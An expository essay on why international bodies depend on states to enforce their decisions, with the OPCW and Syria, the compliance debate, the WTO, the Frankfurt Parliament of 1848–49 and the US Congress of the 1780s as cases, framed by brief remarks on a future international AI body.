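# International bodies without enforcement of their own: why they depend on national authorities, and what that means for AI

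## Why international bodies must ask states to act

International bodies are organisations that states create by treaty to handle matters that cross borders, such as trade, epidemics, pollution and weapons. Most can make or interpret rules, and many can find out who has broken them. Very few can do much about a violation with their own staff and money. They need a government to cut off trade, arrest a suspect or close a factory, and the government may decline. An international body for artificial intelligence (AI) would also depend on governments, because the data centers that train and run AI systems are on the territory of states and subject to their laws and police.

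Syria's chemical weapons are a fairly recent example. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the treaty banning such weapons, which Syria joined in 2013. In April 2020, OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah three years earlier. The OPCW's governing council gave Bashar al-Assad's government ninety days to declare the weapons and the sites where it had made them. The government did not comply by the deadline, and in April 2021 the member states suspended Syria's right to vote in the organisation. The members had few stronger options. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, points out in *Why the U.S. Sometimes Supports International Treaty Enforcement* that they can only "recommend collective measures" or refer grave cases to the UN Security Council, where any of five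 permanent members can veto a response. The foundation doubted that anyone who had followed Assad's gas attacks would find those threats potent.

The OPCW had inspectors, so it could carry out monitoring, which means only finding out what a party is doing. It had little capacity for enforcement, which means making a party comply, or stopping or penalising it when it does not. A body's executive is the officials, money and force it uses to carry out its own decisions. The OPCW's executive could analyse samples for sarin, but it was far too small to make Damascus hand anything over.

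Independent enforcement is enforcement that an international body can carry out without a new decision by a member state. States consent to all of a body's powers at some point, usually by signing a treaty, but bodies differ in whether states can decide again after a breach, when responding would burden them. Under the usual arrangement, enforcement through states, they can, because the body relies on national governments, courts, police or armies to carry out its decisions, and these may not act.

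### Five steps from rule to response

Between a rule and its effect on someone who breaks it there are five steps, and a different actor can hold each of them:

1. Someone makes the rule.
2. Someone detects a breach.
3. Someone declares, with authority, that a breach has occurred.
4. Someone decides the response.
5. Someone carries the response out.

In the Syrian case, the treaty's members made the rule, OPCW investigators detected the breach, and the organisation declared it. The members, meeting as a conference, decided to suspend Syria's vote, which they could do themselves by no longer counting it. Anything that would have hurt the Syrian government more, such as a trade ban, an asset freeze or an air strike, needed ministries and armed forces that the OPCW did not have.

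Roughly speaking, most international bodies can take the first three steps in some form, share the fourth with their members, and cannot take the fifth. Sometimes the gap starts at an earlier step. The World Health Organization's rules on epidemics rely mainly on an annual report that each state writes about itself, and outside evaluations are voluntary, according to *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic* (2025). The same article reports that some states refused to share data, drugs or vaccines in past health emergencies.

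National law often provides part of the enforcement that international agreements lack. *A Critical Evaluation of International Agreements Towards a Revised Categorization* (2023) graded ten agreements on conservation areas that cross borders in southern Africa. All ten got the lowest grade for enforcement at the regional level, where a government with a grievance against its neighbour could do little except withdraw from the agreement. At the national level, two got an A and four got a B, because each country already had its own conservation laws and people to apply them.

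### Why states keep the last step

International bodies must ask states to act partly because, under the legal doctrine of sovereignty, no treaty binds a state that has not consented to it. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) calls this the most basic principle of international law. The states that must grant a body enforcement power are therefore the ones it might later use that power against. Treaty negotiations also tend to run by consensus, so a large state that expects to be a target can keep the power out of the text.

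International bodies also lack control of territory, a more practical obstacle that remains even when every government is willing. The American lawyers Chayes and Chayes contrast two kinds of treaty. The 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water covered something only states do, and any state can comply by not testing. A treaty to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30 percent aims to change what power stations and drivers do. To comply, a government has to pass a law or decree, write detailed regulations, and then inspect and penalise private firms. An international body can't legislate inside the country and has no local inspectorate, so it needs national authorities to do the work as well as to permit it.

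International bodies also lack the tax revenue and armies that states have. They rely on members' contributions and borrow any troops they use. A force able to coerce a large state would cost roughly as much as a large state spends on defence, and the members would have to pay for it, including those it might be used against.

States would also have to trust a body with its own power of enforcement. If it could compel a violator, it could also compel its founders, and nobody who signs the treaty knows who will control the body in twenty years. Small states fear that large ones will run it, and large states fear being outvoted. Some designers have tried to avoid this problem by having the central body act on individuals rather than governments, as the framers of the United States Constitution did in 1787.

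### Why ten states may let a breach stand

Simple arithmetic shows why states that keep control of enforcement will often not act, even when a breach harms them.

Suppose a breach by an outsider makes each of ten states lose 10, and any one of them could stop it by spending 30. A state that acted alone would spend 30 to save itself 10, leaving it 20 worse off than if it had put up with the breach. Each state makes the same calculation, so none acts, and together they lose 100 when spending 30 would have prevented the loss.

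Sharing the cost changes the result. The table compares each outcome with leaving the breach alone.

| States that share the cost | Cost to each | Net gain to each payer | Net gain to each state that stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | −20 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 10 | 3 | 7 | (none stays out) |

If all ten pay 3, each comes out 7 ahead. But a state that stays out while others act gains the full 10 (last column), so each prefers that the others pay. Suppose five states have agreed to share, at 6 each. Any one of them can leave and still benefit, because the remaining four still find it worth acting. No state has reason to leave a group of four, because the other three would only break even and have no reason to continue, so the leaver would lose its gain of 2.5. Voluntary sharing therefore tends to shrink to four payers and six free riders, and the ten states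 may spend a long time arguing over which six don't pay.

A binding arrangement made in advance works better. If each state commits to paying 3 whenever the body declares a breach, no state can free-ride, and the commitment may deter an outsider who knows of it. But someone must still collect the 3 from a state that changes its mind, which is the original problem on a smaller scale. A fund that states fill beforehand avoids this problem, and it also gives the body a small executive power of its own.

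In practice, costs do not fall equally. A trade ban hurts the violator's neighbours and main suppliers most. One state may lose so much from a breach (say 40) that it gains by acting alone, and it then in effect chooses which breaches get a response. The political scientist Ronald Mitchell, quoted in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996), observed that a single violation may cost the other parties too little to warrant a response. If they respond by breaking the treaty themselves, they also hurt the parties that kept it.

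### Whether compliance needs enforcement

All this would matter less if states mostly kept their promises anyway. Chayes and Chayes thought it more useful to assume that states tend to comply, but they called this an assumption because, they argued, nobody can measure the general rate of compliance. For example, there is no clear way to weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. The realist claim that states comply only when it suits them is equally untestable.

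Chayes and Chayes give three reasons why states tend to comply with treaties. Governments have little time to reweigh the pros and cons, so officials follow the established rule unless something has clearly changed. Each state has already protected its interests during long treaty negotiations, and has sometimes changed its view of what those interests are. Officials also feel that they ought to obey the law, and Chayes and Chayes reject the idea that this motive is only a form of calculation.

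In their view, states seldom breach treaties wilfully. More often, breaches occur because the text is ambiguous. A 1972 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union restricted large missile-warning radars to the "periphery" of each country. The Soviets put some up to 400 kilometres from the border, which was arguably still on the periphery, and the Americans did not react. The Soviets then built one at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the border, which was clearly outside it. Other breaches occur because states are unable to comply. When the Soviet Union broke up, several successor states may have lacked the skills and money to destroy the nuclear weapons it had promised to destroy. Still others occur because the social and economic changes that a treaty calls for take time.

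If this diagnosis is right, punishment is mostly the wrong remedy. Chayes and Chayes write that sanctions are costly, hard to mobilise and of doubtful effect, so states seldom use them. Clearer procedures for settling disputes, technical and financial help, and openness about what each party is doing should achieve more, and a body without an executive can provide all three.

Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is generally good and enforcement rare, but they deny that good compliance shows enforcement to be unnecessary. In their analogy, a school board member who favours budget cuts attends concerts in her own district, where the orchestras have lost three quarters of their rehearsals, and in a rival district that has not cut its support for music. She hears few wrong notes in either and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, overlooking that the orchestras with fewer rehearsals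 may have switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose which treaties to join, and they avoid those they expect to break.

What one has to control for, then, is difficulty. Downs and colleagues call it depth of cooperation, and define it as the extent to which a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Their model has two states that would each charge tariffs of 100 percent if left to themselves. A treaty cuts both tariffs equally. Each state gains from the treaty, but for one period it gains still more by cheating while the other complies. The other state then answers by dropping the treaty for *n* periods. Cheating does not pay as long as

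G ≤ B(δ + δ² + … + δⁿ),

where G is the extra one-period gain from cheating, B is the benefit per period of having the treaty, and δ is the weight a state gives to the next period compared with this one. Downs and colleagues set δ at 0.95. With two periods of punishment the bracket comes to about 1.85, and with punishment that never ends it comes to 19. As the tariff cut gets deeper, G rises faster than B. In their figures a 5 percent cut holds with two periods of punishment. The deepest cut that can hold at all, with permanent punishment, is about 37 percent.

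Their historical evidence mostly fits. The American-Soviet arms agreement of 1972 froze launchers for long-range land-based missiles at the existing level, at a time when the United States was building none. The follow-up treaty of 1979 allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Most of the cuts in emissions that damage the ozone layer came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that required them. The Washington Naval Treaty, which the main naval powers signed in 1922, required much more of its parties but had no effective enforcement, and they broke it repeatedly. Two American carriers were about 3,000 tons over the limit, and the Japanese cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20 percent, too much to be explained by ambiguous terms or an inability to comply.

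The strategic arms reduction treaty that Washington and Moscow concluded at the end of the cold war is an awkward case for Downs and colleagues, because it cut delivery vehicles by about 30 percent and warheads by 40 percent without strong enforcement. They answer that the comparison rests on the plans of a Soviet system that no longer existed, so the treaty may have been shallower than it looks. That is a fair answer, but it makes their thesis harder to refute, because one can explain away almost any deep treaty without enforcement by pointing to a change in what the parties wanted.

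The two camps disagree less than their tone implies. Chayes and Chayes themselves write that essential parties may refuse strict rules when compliance is doubtful, and settle for something looser. This is the selection effect that Downs and colleagues describe. The two camps disagree mainly about how often states face a strong temptation to cheat, which Downs and colleagues concede nobody can observe directly. An international body may need only monitoring and advice if its members have to do little more than they would have done anyway. The case for enforcement is much stronger if they have to give up something valuable that a rival might keep.

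### Exclusion as enforcement

Enforcement need not involve force. In *Outcasting* (2011), the legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro argued that law can also work when other members of the community shut a rule-breaker out of the benefits of cooperation. They were objecting to the common view that international law is not really law because it has no police. One of their examples is medieval Iceland, which had courts but no police. A court could declare a man an outlaw, and he then lost the law's protection.

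The World Trade Organization (WTO) is the best-known modern case. Members give each other access to their markets, and when one of them breaks the rules, an injured member may withdraw some of that access. Under the WTO's predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), either party to a dispute could veto both the ruling and the retaliation, and Downs and colleagues note that members used sanctions only once in its history. Under the agreement that created the WTO in 1995, rulings and permission to retaliate take effect unless every member objects. Of the five steps, the complaining state usually detects the breach, a panel declares it, the WTO authorises the response, and the injured state carries it out by raising its own tariffs. This eases the problem of the ten states, because the state that acts has a stake in the dispute, but the WTO still depends on governments. In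 December 2019 its appeals body lost its quorum because the United States had blocked new appointments, and from then on a losing state could stall a ruling by appealing to a body that could not hear the case.

A body with money to lend can do some of the excluding itself. In 1952, the International Monetary Fund interpreted its founding agreement as allowing it to make loans depend on a borrower's economic performance. Making money, membership or access depend on compliance is called conditionality. Loan conditions can influence only states that want the loan.

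Exclusion works where there is a benefit to take away. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* (2015) contrasts trade with human rights on this point. A government that mistreats its own citizens is not denying other governments a benefit that they could deny it in return, so human rights treaties rely instead on reports, monitoring and individual complaints.

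### A review of 224 studies

Until recently, each side in this debate argued mostly from cases it had chosen. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, applied the methods of medical research to the question. They searched 11 databases and reviewed 24,096 records, as Steven Hoffman recounts in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. They kept 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties among more than two countries. About 82 of these went into a meta-analysis, which pools results statistically, and the work covered 53 treaties in all. To compare outcomes as different as child labour and trade flows, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error.

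Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Pooled results for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security showed no significant effect in the intended direction. Some results were the opposite of what was intended. For example, studies associated the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child with more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest in their policy brief, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic credit and face few consequences afterwards.

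The team also compared four design features in the treaties outside trade and finance: procedures for complaints, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement, meaning that a court, committee or other legal authority could impose a specific penalty such as a fine or expulsion, was associated with better results. This is evidence against the remedies Chayes and Chayes preferred, especially transparency. Other findings fit their view better. Effects were larger when researchers measured them around the time of signing than after ratification or entry into force, which suggests that the negotiation itself changes behaviour. Mathieu Poirier, a member of the team, also says in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that trade treaties worked with or without an enforcement mechanism. One possible reason is that a trading partner can retaliate informally, whatever the treaty provides.

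The finding on enforcement probably deserves moderate weight. The 53 treaties are a tiny share of the more than 250,000 in existence, and they are the ones researchers chose to study quantitatively. A Z-statistic shows the direction of an effect and how clearly it stands out from chance, but little about its size. States also choose which treaties include penalties. The review overstates what penalties achieve if states add them where they already meant to comply, and understates it if they add them where the temptation to cheat is greatest. The category of enforcement is also loose. The review's protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants* (2016), listed "naming and shaming" as an enforcement mechanism, alongside fines and legal penalties. The political scientists Skodvin and Hovi, whom the Heritage Foundation cites, would exclude it because they count only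 the threat or use of material consequences.

*Non-trade objectives in trade agreements*, published in World Commerce Review, reports contrary evidence from a study of clauses on matters such as labour standards and civil rights that governments attach to trade deals. The study found almost no significant effects where the clauses were enforceable, and the one exception was a decline in workers' representation. Even when a clause is enforceable, most such deals leave it to a government to bring the complaint and impose the penalty.

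## The Frankfurt Parliament of 1848–49

The Frankfurt Parliament, formally the German National Assembly, was the first parliament elected by voters across the German states. It met in St Paul's Church in Frankfurt from May 1848 to May 1849, passed laws for about 38 states and wrote a constitution for a united Germany. The government it appointed had hardly any officials, money or soldiers of its own, so it usually had to ask the states to carry out its decisions. The two largest states, Prussia and Austria, increasingly refused.

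### A parliament above 38 states

The states belonged to the German Confederation, which the Congress of Vienna had created in 1815 after the wars against Napoleon. Its members ranged from two great powers, the Austrian Empire and the kingdom of Prussia, to free cities such as Hamburg. The founders deliberately chose a league of sovereign states over a federal state, as the historian Jörn Leonhard explains in *Die Revolution von 1848/49* (2025), a booklet from bpb, the German government's agency for civic education. The founding treaty committed the league to keeping Germany secure and the member states independent and inviolable. The Confederation's only common institution was the Diet, a standing conference of government envoys in Frankfurt, and amending the treaty required every member's consent.

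In February 1848 a revolution in Paris overthrew the French king, and within weeks uprisings broke out in much of Germany. Frightened princes dismissed their ministers and appointed liberals. The opposition wanted civil rights and a German nation state, and its leaders called for an elected assembly to write a constitution. The Diet gave way and asked the state governments to hold elections. Each state ran its own, with one deputy for every 50,000 inhabitants, and by one estimate about 85 percent of men could vote. Czech districts in Bohemia and Moravia boycotted the election, which left 585 seats. The deputies first met on 18 May.

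The Assembly resembled an international body in that it claimed authority over states that each still had a ruler, an army, courts and a treasury. The comparison fails in other ways. Voters chose the deputies, who based their authority on the sovereignty of the people rather than on a treaty, and who meant to found a nation state in which Prussia or Bavaria would be something like a province. Rulers therefore had more to fear from the Assembly than governments usually have from an international organisation. But the Assembly also had the support of a large public, at least at first, which few international organisations have.

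### The Provisional Central Power

A constitution would take months, and the deputies wanted a government in the meantime. They disagreed about whether they could create one without the princes' consent. Heinrich von Gagern, the Assembly's president, proposed that they go ahead without it and put a prince at the head of the government. On 28 June 1848 the deputies voted by 450 to 100 to set up the Provisional Central Power, and the next day they elected Archduke John of Austria as regent with 436 of 548 votes. John was a Habsburg with a liberal reputation who had married a postmaster's daughter, so he offended fewer people than any other candidate.

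The regent answered to nobody, but he could act only through ministers, who answered to the Assembly. According to Ableitinger's *Der „Reichsverweser“ Erzherzog Johann 1848/49* (1998), the law gave the Central Power wide powers on paper. It was in charge of Germany's general security and welfare, had supreme command of all armed forces, represented Germany abroad, and could make war and peace with the Assembly's agreement. However, Article 14 required it to reach an understanding with the state governments "so far as feasible", which Ableitinger reads as a sign that it had no administration of its own. The deputies had also narrowly voted down a clause that would have obliged the Central Power to carry out the Assembly's decisions.

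The ministries had to start from nothing. At the end of August 1848 the whole government employed 26 people. By mid-February 1849 it had 105, of whom about 35 worked in the war ministry and had done the same job for the Diet. Most of its diplomats also worked for state governments. Georg von Cochenhausen, a Hessian officer, worked for the Central Power from October 1848 and in its last week also represented his own state there, according to biographies of officials compiled by the Bundesarchiv, Germany's federal archive.

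Money was at least as scarce. The Central Power inherited the Diet's fund for maintaining the Confederation's fortresses and spent it within months, mainly on warships. It could not levy taxes, and the states would not contribute more than they had already promised the Diet, a problem the American Congress also had in the 1780s. Austria, which was fighting in Italy and Hungary, could hardly have paid anyway. The government soon struggled to pay salaries.

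It was also somewhat unclear whether the government's authority came from the Assembly or the princes. Before the Assembly's delegation reached Archduke John, the Diet had informed him by letter that the princes had chosen him too. On 12 July the Diet ended its work and transferred its powers to him. This helped at the time because it gave the regent a legal claim on the Confederation's troops that the Assembly could not have given him, but it also meant he could later say he owed his office to the governments.

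### Command of other people's armies

The first four of the five steps from rule to response gave the Assembly little trouble. It made the rules, and it needed no inspectors, because governments that defied it did so in public. It could declare a breach and choose a response by majority vote. Nearly all the tests that followed concerned the fifth step, who would carry out the response.

The earliest conflict concerned a parade. On 16 July Eduard von Peucker, a Prussian general and the regent's minister of war, informed the state governments that the regent was now the highest military authority in Germany. He ordered every garrison to turn out on 6 August, listen to a proclamation and cheer the regent three times. King Frederick William IV forbade any parade in Prussia that day. The war minister in Vienna also refused, and the Austrian cabinet insisted on a protest. The regent, Archduke John,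 was then in Vienna as acting head of the Austrian government, so he had to send the protest to himself.

The three cheers were a trivial demand, but Prussia and Austria would not accept that anyone in Frankfurt could give their soldiers orders, and the Central Power could not make them obey. It kept formal command of the Confederation's army, but that army made up less than half of the states' standing forces, and its officers were loyal first to their own princes. A day before Peucker's circular, the Assembly had voted to double the army by raising recruitment to 2 percent of the population. The states would have had to provide the men and the money, and several state parliaments objected.

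The next test was a war over the duchies of Schleswig and Holstein. They shared a ruler with Denmark, but many of their inhabitants were German, and Holstein belonged to the Confederation. When the Danish king moved to absorb Schleswig in March 1848, German nationalists there rebelled. The Diet asked Prussia to protect the duchies, and by May a Prussian army had entered Jutland. Russia, Britain and Sweden pressed Prussia to stop. The Prussian commander, General Wrangel, rejected a first set of terms in July, saying he took his orders from the Central Power and not from Berlin. So for a few weeks the regent did have a general who claimed to obey him, and the regent ordered a further corps of 30,000 men to support the campaign.

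On 26 August Prussia signed an armistice with Denmark at Malmö, under which all German troops would leave the duchies. The text did not mention the Central Power. Historians differ on how far Prussia had acted without the Central Power's approval. Ableitinger writes that Prussia did not consult it, although the law of 28 June reserved decisions on war and peace to Frankfurt. Sieberer and Herrmann (2020), in *Short-lived Parliamentarisation in 19th-century Germany*, say that the Central Power had authorised Prussia to negotiate, and that Prussia then ignored the conditions. Both accounts can be true if Prussia had permission to negotiate but did not ask again before signing.

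The regent's ministers disliked the armistice but wanted to accept it, because the alternative might be a European war. On 5 September the Assembly voted by 238 to 221 to stop it from taking effect. The ministers resigned, knowing, as Ableitinger puts it, that they had no means of doing what the majority demanded. The regent asked the historian Friedrich Christoph Dahlmann, who had led the opposition to the armistice, to form a government that would carry out his own motion. The regent wrote in his diary that Dahlmann had started the fire and should now put it out. Dahlmann could not find enough ministers, and neither could the man who tried after him. Meanwhile, Denmark made some concessions. On 16 September the Assembly accepted the armistice by 257 to 236.

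### The September rising and the death of Robert Blum

Many on the left saw the second vote as a betrayal. Within days a crowd rose in Frankfurt and murdered two conservative deputies, Felix Lichnowsky and Hans von Auerswald. The Central Power had no reliable troops in the city, so it sent for Prussian and Austrian soldiers from the fortress at Mainz. Together with Hessian troops, they cleared the barricades and restored order, but the Assembly now depended for its safety on the same monarchies that had just overruled it. The regent had the legal right to act, since he was responsible for general security, and Ableitinger defends his declaration of a state of siege on that basis.

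Those monarchies were recovering. In early October a revolution in Vienna drove the Austrian court out of the city. The Assembly tried and failed to mediate, and the Austrian army retook Vienna. The army arrested several people, including Robert Blum, a leader of the democratic left in Frankfurt who had parliamentary immunity as a member of the Assembly. General Windisch-Grätz ignored his immunity and had a military court try him. A firing squad shot Blum on 9 November, and the Assembly could only protest.

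Immunity is about the least that a parliament needs from the governments beneath it, and in this case nobody disputed what the rule required or that Austria had broken it. Friedrich Engels, writing in 1852, said that events in Vienna and Berlin proved the Assembly had been "a mere debating club". That is unfair to its legislative work, some of which lasted, but the Assembly did lack practical authority over the Austrian army.

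### The constitution and the end of the Assembly

The deputies went on legislating. In December 1848 the regent proclaimed a law on basic rights such as free movement, a free press and equality before the law. The *Reichsgesetz, betreffend die Grundrechte des deutschen Volkes*, as published on demokratiegeschichte.eu, barred every state from ever repealing or restricting these rights in its own constitution or laws. The Assembly completed the constitution at the end of March 1849.

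The constitution would have given a German government much of what the Central Power lacked. In e-archiv.li's transcript, *Verfassung des deutschen Reiches*, the states keep their troops and appoint most of the officers, but every soldier swears loyalty first to the head of the Reich and to the constitution. The navy belongs to the Reich alone, and § 19, which Lernhelfer's *Verfassung des Deutschen Reiches* (2010) reproduces, forbids any state to keep warships. The money clauses are stronger still. In the copy from ZAAR, a centre for labour law in Munich, the Reich takes what its budget needs from taxes on production and consumption, and the states share what remains. With that clause in force, a Bavarian or Prussian minister could no longer have left the central government without money by refusing to pay.

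But the constitution could take effect only if the states accepted it. On 28 March the Assembly elected Frederick William IV of Prussia as hereditary emperor, with 290 votes and 248 abstentions. It had some reason to expect Prussia's agreement, because the Prussian government had said in January that it could accept the idea of a hereditary emperor, and had supported the first draft. By mid-April, 28 governments, most of them of small states, had recognised the constitution. The kings of Bavaria, Saxony and Hanover waited to see what Prussia would do. Austria had already denounced the text and recalled its deputies. In late April Frederick William refused both the crown and the constitution (on the 28th according to Sieberer and Herrmann, on the 21st in other accounts), and the three kings then rejected the constitution too. Württemberg was the only kingdom to accept it.

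Although 28 of some 38 states had agreed, it made almost no difference, because the other ten or so included nearly all the states with strong armies.

The Assembly then lost control of its executive. Gagern, by then prime minister, asked the regent to press the princes to accept the constitution. The regent replied that the law of 28 June barred him from any part in constitution-making, and Gagern resigned on 10 May. The regent replaced him with Maximilian Grävell, a conservative with almost no support among the deputies. They passed a motion of no confidence in him by 191 to 12. Every earlier cabinet had left office when it lost its majority, but Grävell stayed. He told the Assembly that the regent held his power from the governments and would return it only to them, a claim supported by the Diet's letter of the previous summer.

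Prussia withdrew its deputies in mid-May, and most of the liberals went home. At the end of the month the remaining deputies, mostly democrats, moved to Stuttgart, the capital of Württemberg, to escape approaching troops. On 6 June they elected five regents, listed in Archontology's *Germany*, to replace Archduke John. But he kept control of the ministries and of the Confederation's troops.

Württemberg was now the Assembly's host state (the state where an institution, facility or suspect is physically located). Its leading minister, Friedrich Römer, was himself a deputy and had suggested the move to Stuttgart. He changed his mind as the Prussian army advanced through neighbouring Baden and the deputies began to give orders that only his government was entitled to give. On 17 June he told them that they could no longer meet anywhere in Württemberg. The next day soldiers occupied their hall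 before the sitting began. The deputies marched through the streets in protest, the soldiers dispersed them without bloodshed, and the government expelled those who were not from Württemberg. The government of a modest-sized, friendly state was able to end a parliament that claimed authority over all of Germany because the parliament was sitting in its capital.

### What the Central Power could do

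Contemporaries mocked the regent as "John Lackland", and for a long time historians mostly agreed. More recent work is more favorable. *Die Regierung der Paulskirche* (2023), by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the research service of today's German parliament, finds little reason to doubt that the Central Power was effective as long as it acted to maintain law and order. The Central Power put down the Frankfurt rising in September 1848, and its troops fought the insurrections of spring 1849.

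The Provisional Central Power could also intervene in small states. Between September 1848 and the early summer of 1849, it sent out "Imperial Commissioners" and sometimes ordered military action to contain unrest in several states, according to the historians Karsten Ruppert and Thomas Stockinger in Planet Clio's *So what was the “Provisional Central Power”*. One such operation took place in Thuringia, a region of very small duchies and principalities. The responsible commissioner's files on the occupation by Reich troops, Bundesarchiv's *Besetzung der thüringischen Staaten durch Reichstruppen*, run from August 1848 to February 1849.

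All of these operations depended on soldiers whom state governments were willing to lend. When a large state also wanted order restored, it sent troops and the Central Power provided the legal authority. No state lent troops to punish Austria for shooting a deputy. Enforcement through the states could therefore be used against the weak but not the strong. In 1849 it also undermined the Assembly, because many of the insurgents whom the regent's troops fought had risen to defend the Assembly's own constitution.

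The fleet was closer to an independent instrument. In June 1848, while Denmark was blockading the north German coast, the Assembly voted to build a navy. Once the Diet's fortress fund became available, the Central Power bought ships quickly, and by mid-October it had three steam corvettes and a sailing frigate in service. It later added several larger steamers and 26 rowing gunboats. Private donors also contributed. In May 1849, with the Assembly close to collapse, its president was still reading out gifts to the fleet, including 4 thalers from a student in Leipzig and about £42 sent through the Hamburg consul in Manila. Most states still limited the fleet by forbidding their trained seamen to serve in it. The fleet also used up the money that might have paid for anything else.

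Some of the Assembly's laws succeeded even though it could not enforce them. It enacted a common code for bills of exchange, the written promises to pay that merchants used as credit, and states brought the code into force through their own legislation. The parliamentary research service counts it among the measures with a lasting effect. Downs and colleagues would predict this of shallow cooperation, because merchants in Hamburg and Leipzig both gained from having the same rules and no government had to give up anything it valued. Ruppert and Stockinger are more reserved about imperial laws in general, writing that the Central Power published them and tried, "with varying success", to get the states to apply them.

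### Whether an army would have changed the outcome

The simplest explanation of the failure is that the Assembly had no army. Sieberer and Herrmann come close to this view when they conclude that parliamentary government failed in Germany because its supporters could not confront the old elites, who controlled the means of coercion. Historians have also offered other causes, not all of which an army would have removed.

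There is good evidence that the Assembly functioned as a parliament, although an older view blames its failure on the deputies, whom a popular rhyme of the time ridiculed as several hundred lawyers and professors. Sieberer and Herrmann tested this view against every roll-call vote the Assembly took. They found that any two of the parties that supported the cabinet voted the same way nearly 90 percent of the time. Cabinet parties were on the winning side in 72 percent of votes, a little below the 76 to 78 percent typical of coalition governments in the twentieth century, while opposition parties were on the winning side in 54 percent. The constitution came from a bargain in which the centre-right accepted equal suffrage and a weaker veto for the emperor in return for votes for a Germany under Prussian leadership. These findings are weaker evidence that division did no harm, since about a fifth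 of the deputies belonged to no party, and the majority that rejected Malmö could not agree on a government to replace the one it had brought down.

Delay probably hurt the Assembly more than division did. The deputies turned to the main body of the constitution only on 19 October, five months after they first met. Many people at the time thought that if the Assembly had offered the Prussian king the crown in the autumn of 1848, while his monarchy was still shaken, he might have had to take it. Nobody can test that, but it fits the sequence of events. The Assembly had no army in June 1848 either, yet the Diet then handed over its powers and the princes accepted the regent. The monarchies grew stronger afterwards. Austria retook Vienna at the end of October. The Prussian king moved Prussia's own elected assembly out of Berlin in November, and by the dates bpb gives, that assembly sat for the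 last time on 5 December.

The recovery of the monarchies therefore explains the timing better than the Assembly's lack of an army does. But the two explanations are hard to separate, because the monarchies recovered by using their armies. The Assembly had no force of its own, so it had only as much power as the large states allowed it, and from the autumn they allowed it very little.

Austria was a separate problem, which an army could have solved only by winning a war. Much of the Austrian Empire was not German. In October 1848 the Assembly voted to include only the empire's German lands, which would have split it in two, and a month later the Austrian prime minister, Prince Schwarzenberg, declared the empire indivisible. After that, the deputies could realistically unite Germany only without Austria and under Prussia, so unification depended on the Prussian king's consent. Prussia eventually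 forced Austria out of German affairs in 1866, but that took a full-scale war between two great powers.

Foreign governments mattered most at Malmö. Russia, Britain and Sweden directed their threats at Berlin because the army in Jutland was mainly Prussian. If the Assembly had commanded that army, it would have received the threats itself and might well have signed much the same armistice. The Central Power's lack of wider recognition also did harm, but less. The United States and some smaller European countries accepted its envoys, while France and Russia did not. Foreign pressure does little to explain why the king refused the crown in April 1849, because he had enough reasons of his own. He believed that he ruled by divine right, and he did not want a crown from a revolution.

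Loss of popular support is the hardest of these explanations to judge. In August 1848 crowds in Cologne cheered the king and the regent but paid little attention to the visiting deputies, and the Assembly lost much of the radical left because of the September rising. Yet in May 1849 people in Saxony, the Palatinate and Baden took up arms for the constitution, and in Baden the garrison at Rastatt mutinied and much of the army joined them. These forces could have become an army for the Assembly, but most of the liberals would not use them. As Leonhard writes, the educated men in St Paul's Church feared violence and social revolution, and many of them preferred no constitution to one that they owed to armed democrats.

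The Assembly was thus partly responsible for its lack of an army. In June 1848 the left had called for a revolutionary government, but the majority chose an archduke and left the princes in control of the soldiers. In May 1849 a committee finally proposed that the troops of the states loyal to the constitution swear an oath to it, and that the Assembly gather an army to enforce it. By then the deputies who might have formed a majority were leaving. On 16 June those who remained at Stuttgart called on all men between 18 and 60 to form a people's army, and two days later they were locked out of their hall.

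## The United States Congress before and after 1787

The American Congress of the 1780s had much the same weakness as the Provisional Central Power in Frankfurt. It could pass resolutions on money and troops, but it depended on thirteen state governments to carry them out. Unlike the Germans of 1849, the Americans soon replaced this arrangement with a federal government with its own taxes, courts and officers.

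Congress was a single chamber in which each state had one vote. Its charter, the Articles of Confederation, let it wage war, make treaties and borrow, but not levy taxes. Congress adopted the Articles in 1777, during the war of independence from Britain, and the last state ratified them in 1781. Any amendment needed the consent of all thirteen state legislatures.

### Requisitions

Congress raised money by requisition. It fixed a total, divided it among the states and told each one what it owed. Article 8 left the state legislatures to levy the taxes, as Grubb (2008) notes in *The Distribution of Congressional Spending During the American Revolution, 1775-1780*. Article 8 also based each state's quota on the value of its land, but Grubb finds that Congress used population instead, probably because nobody had reliable figures for land. Congress assigned quotas of soldiers in the same way.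 A requisition was legally binding, but Congress could not make a state comply.

In the first years of the war, Congress put this problem off by printing paper money, which covered about 77 percent of its spending from 1775 to 1779. By 1779 a paper dollar was worth about a twentieth of its face value in coin, according to *The Constitutional Choices of 1787 and Their Consequences* (Mittal, Rakove and Weingast, 2009). Congress stopped printing money and had to rely mainly on the states and on loans.

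The states paid roughly half of what Congress asked for in 1781 and 1782, according to an estimate in the magazine Financial History (2017). A circular sent with the requisition of 1786, reproduced in the online archive Documenting the American South, covers the next few years. Congress had requisitioned $11.98 million since September 1782 and had received about $3.45 million, or 29 percent, by the end of June 1786. The total appears to include the 1786 requisition, which was not yet due; without it, the share is about 42 percent. About a fifth of the payments came in certificates for interest on the public debt rather than in coin. After paying two and a half years of running costs, Congress had $39,032 left to put towards its debts.

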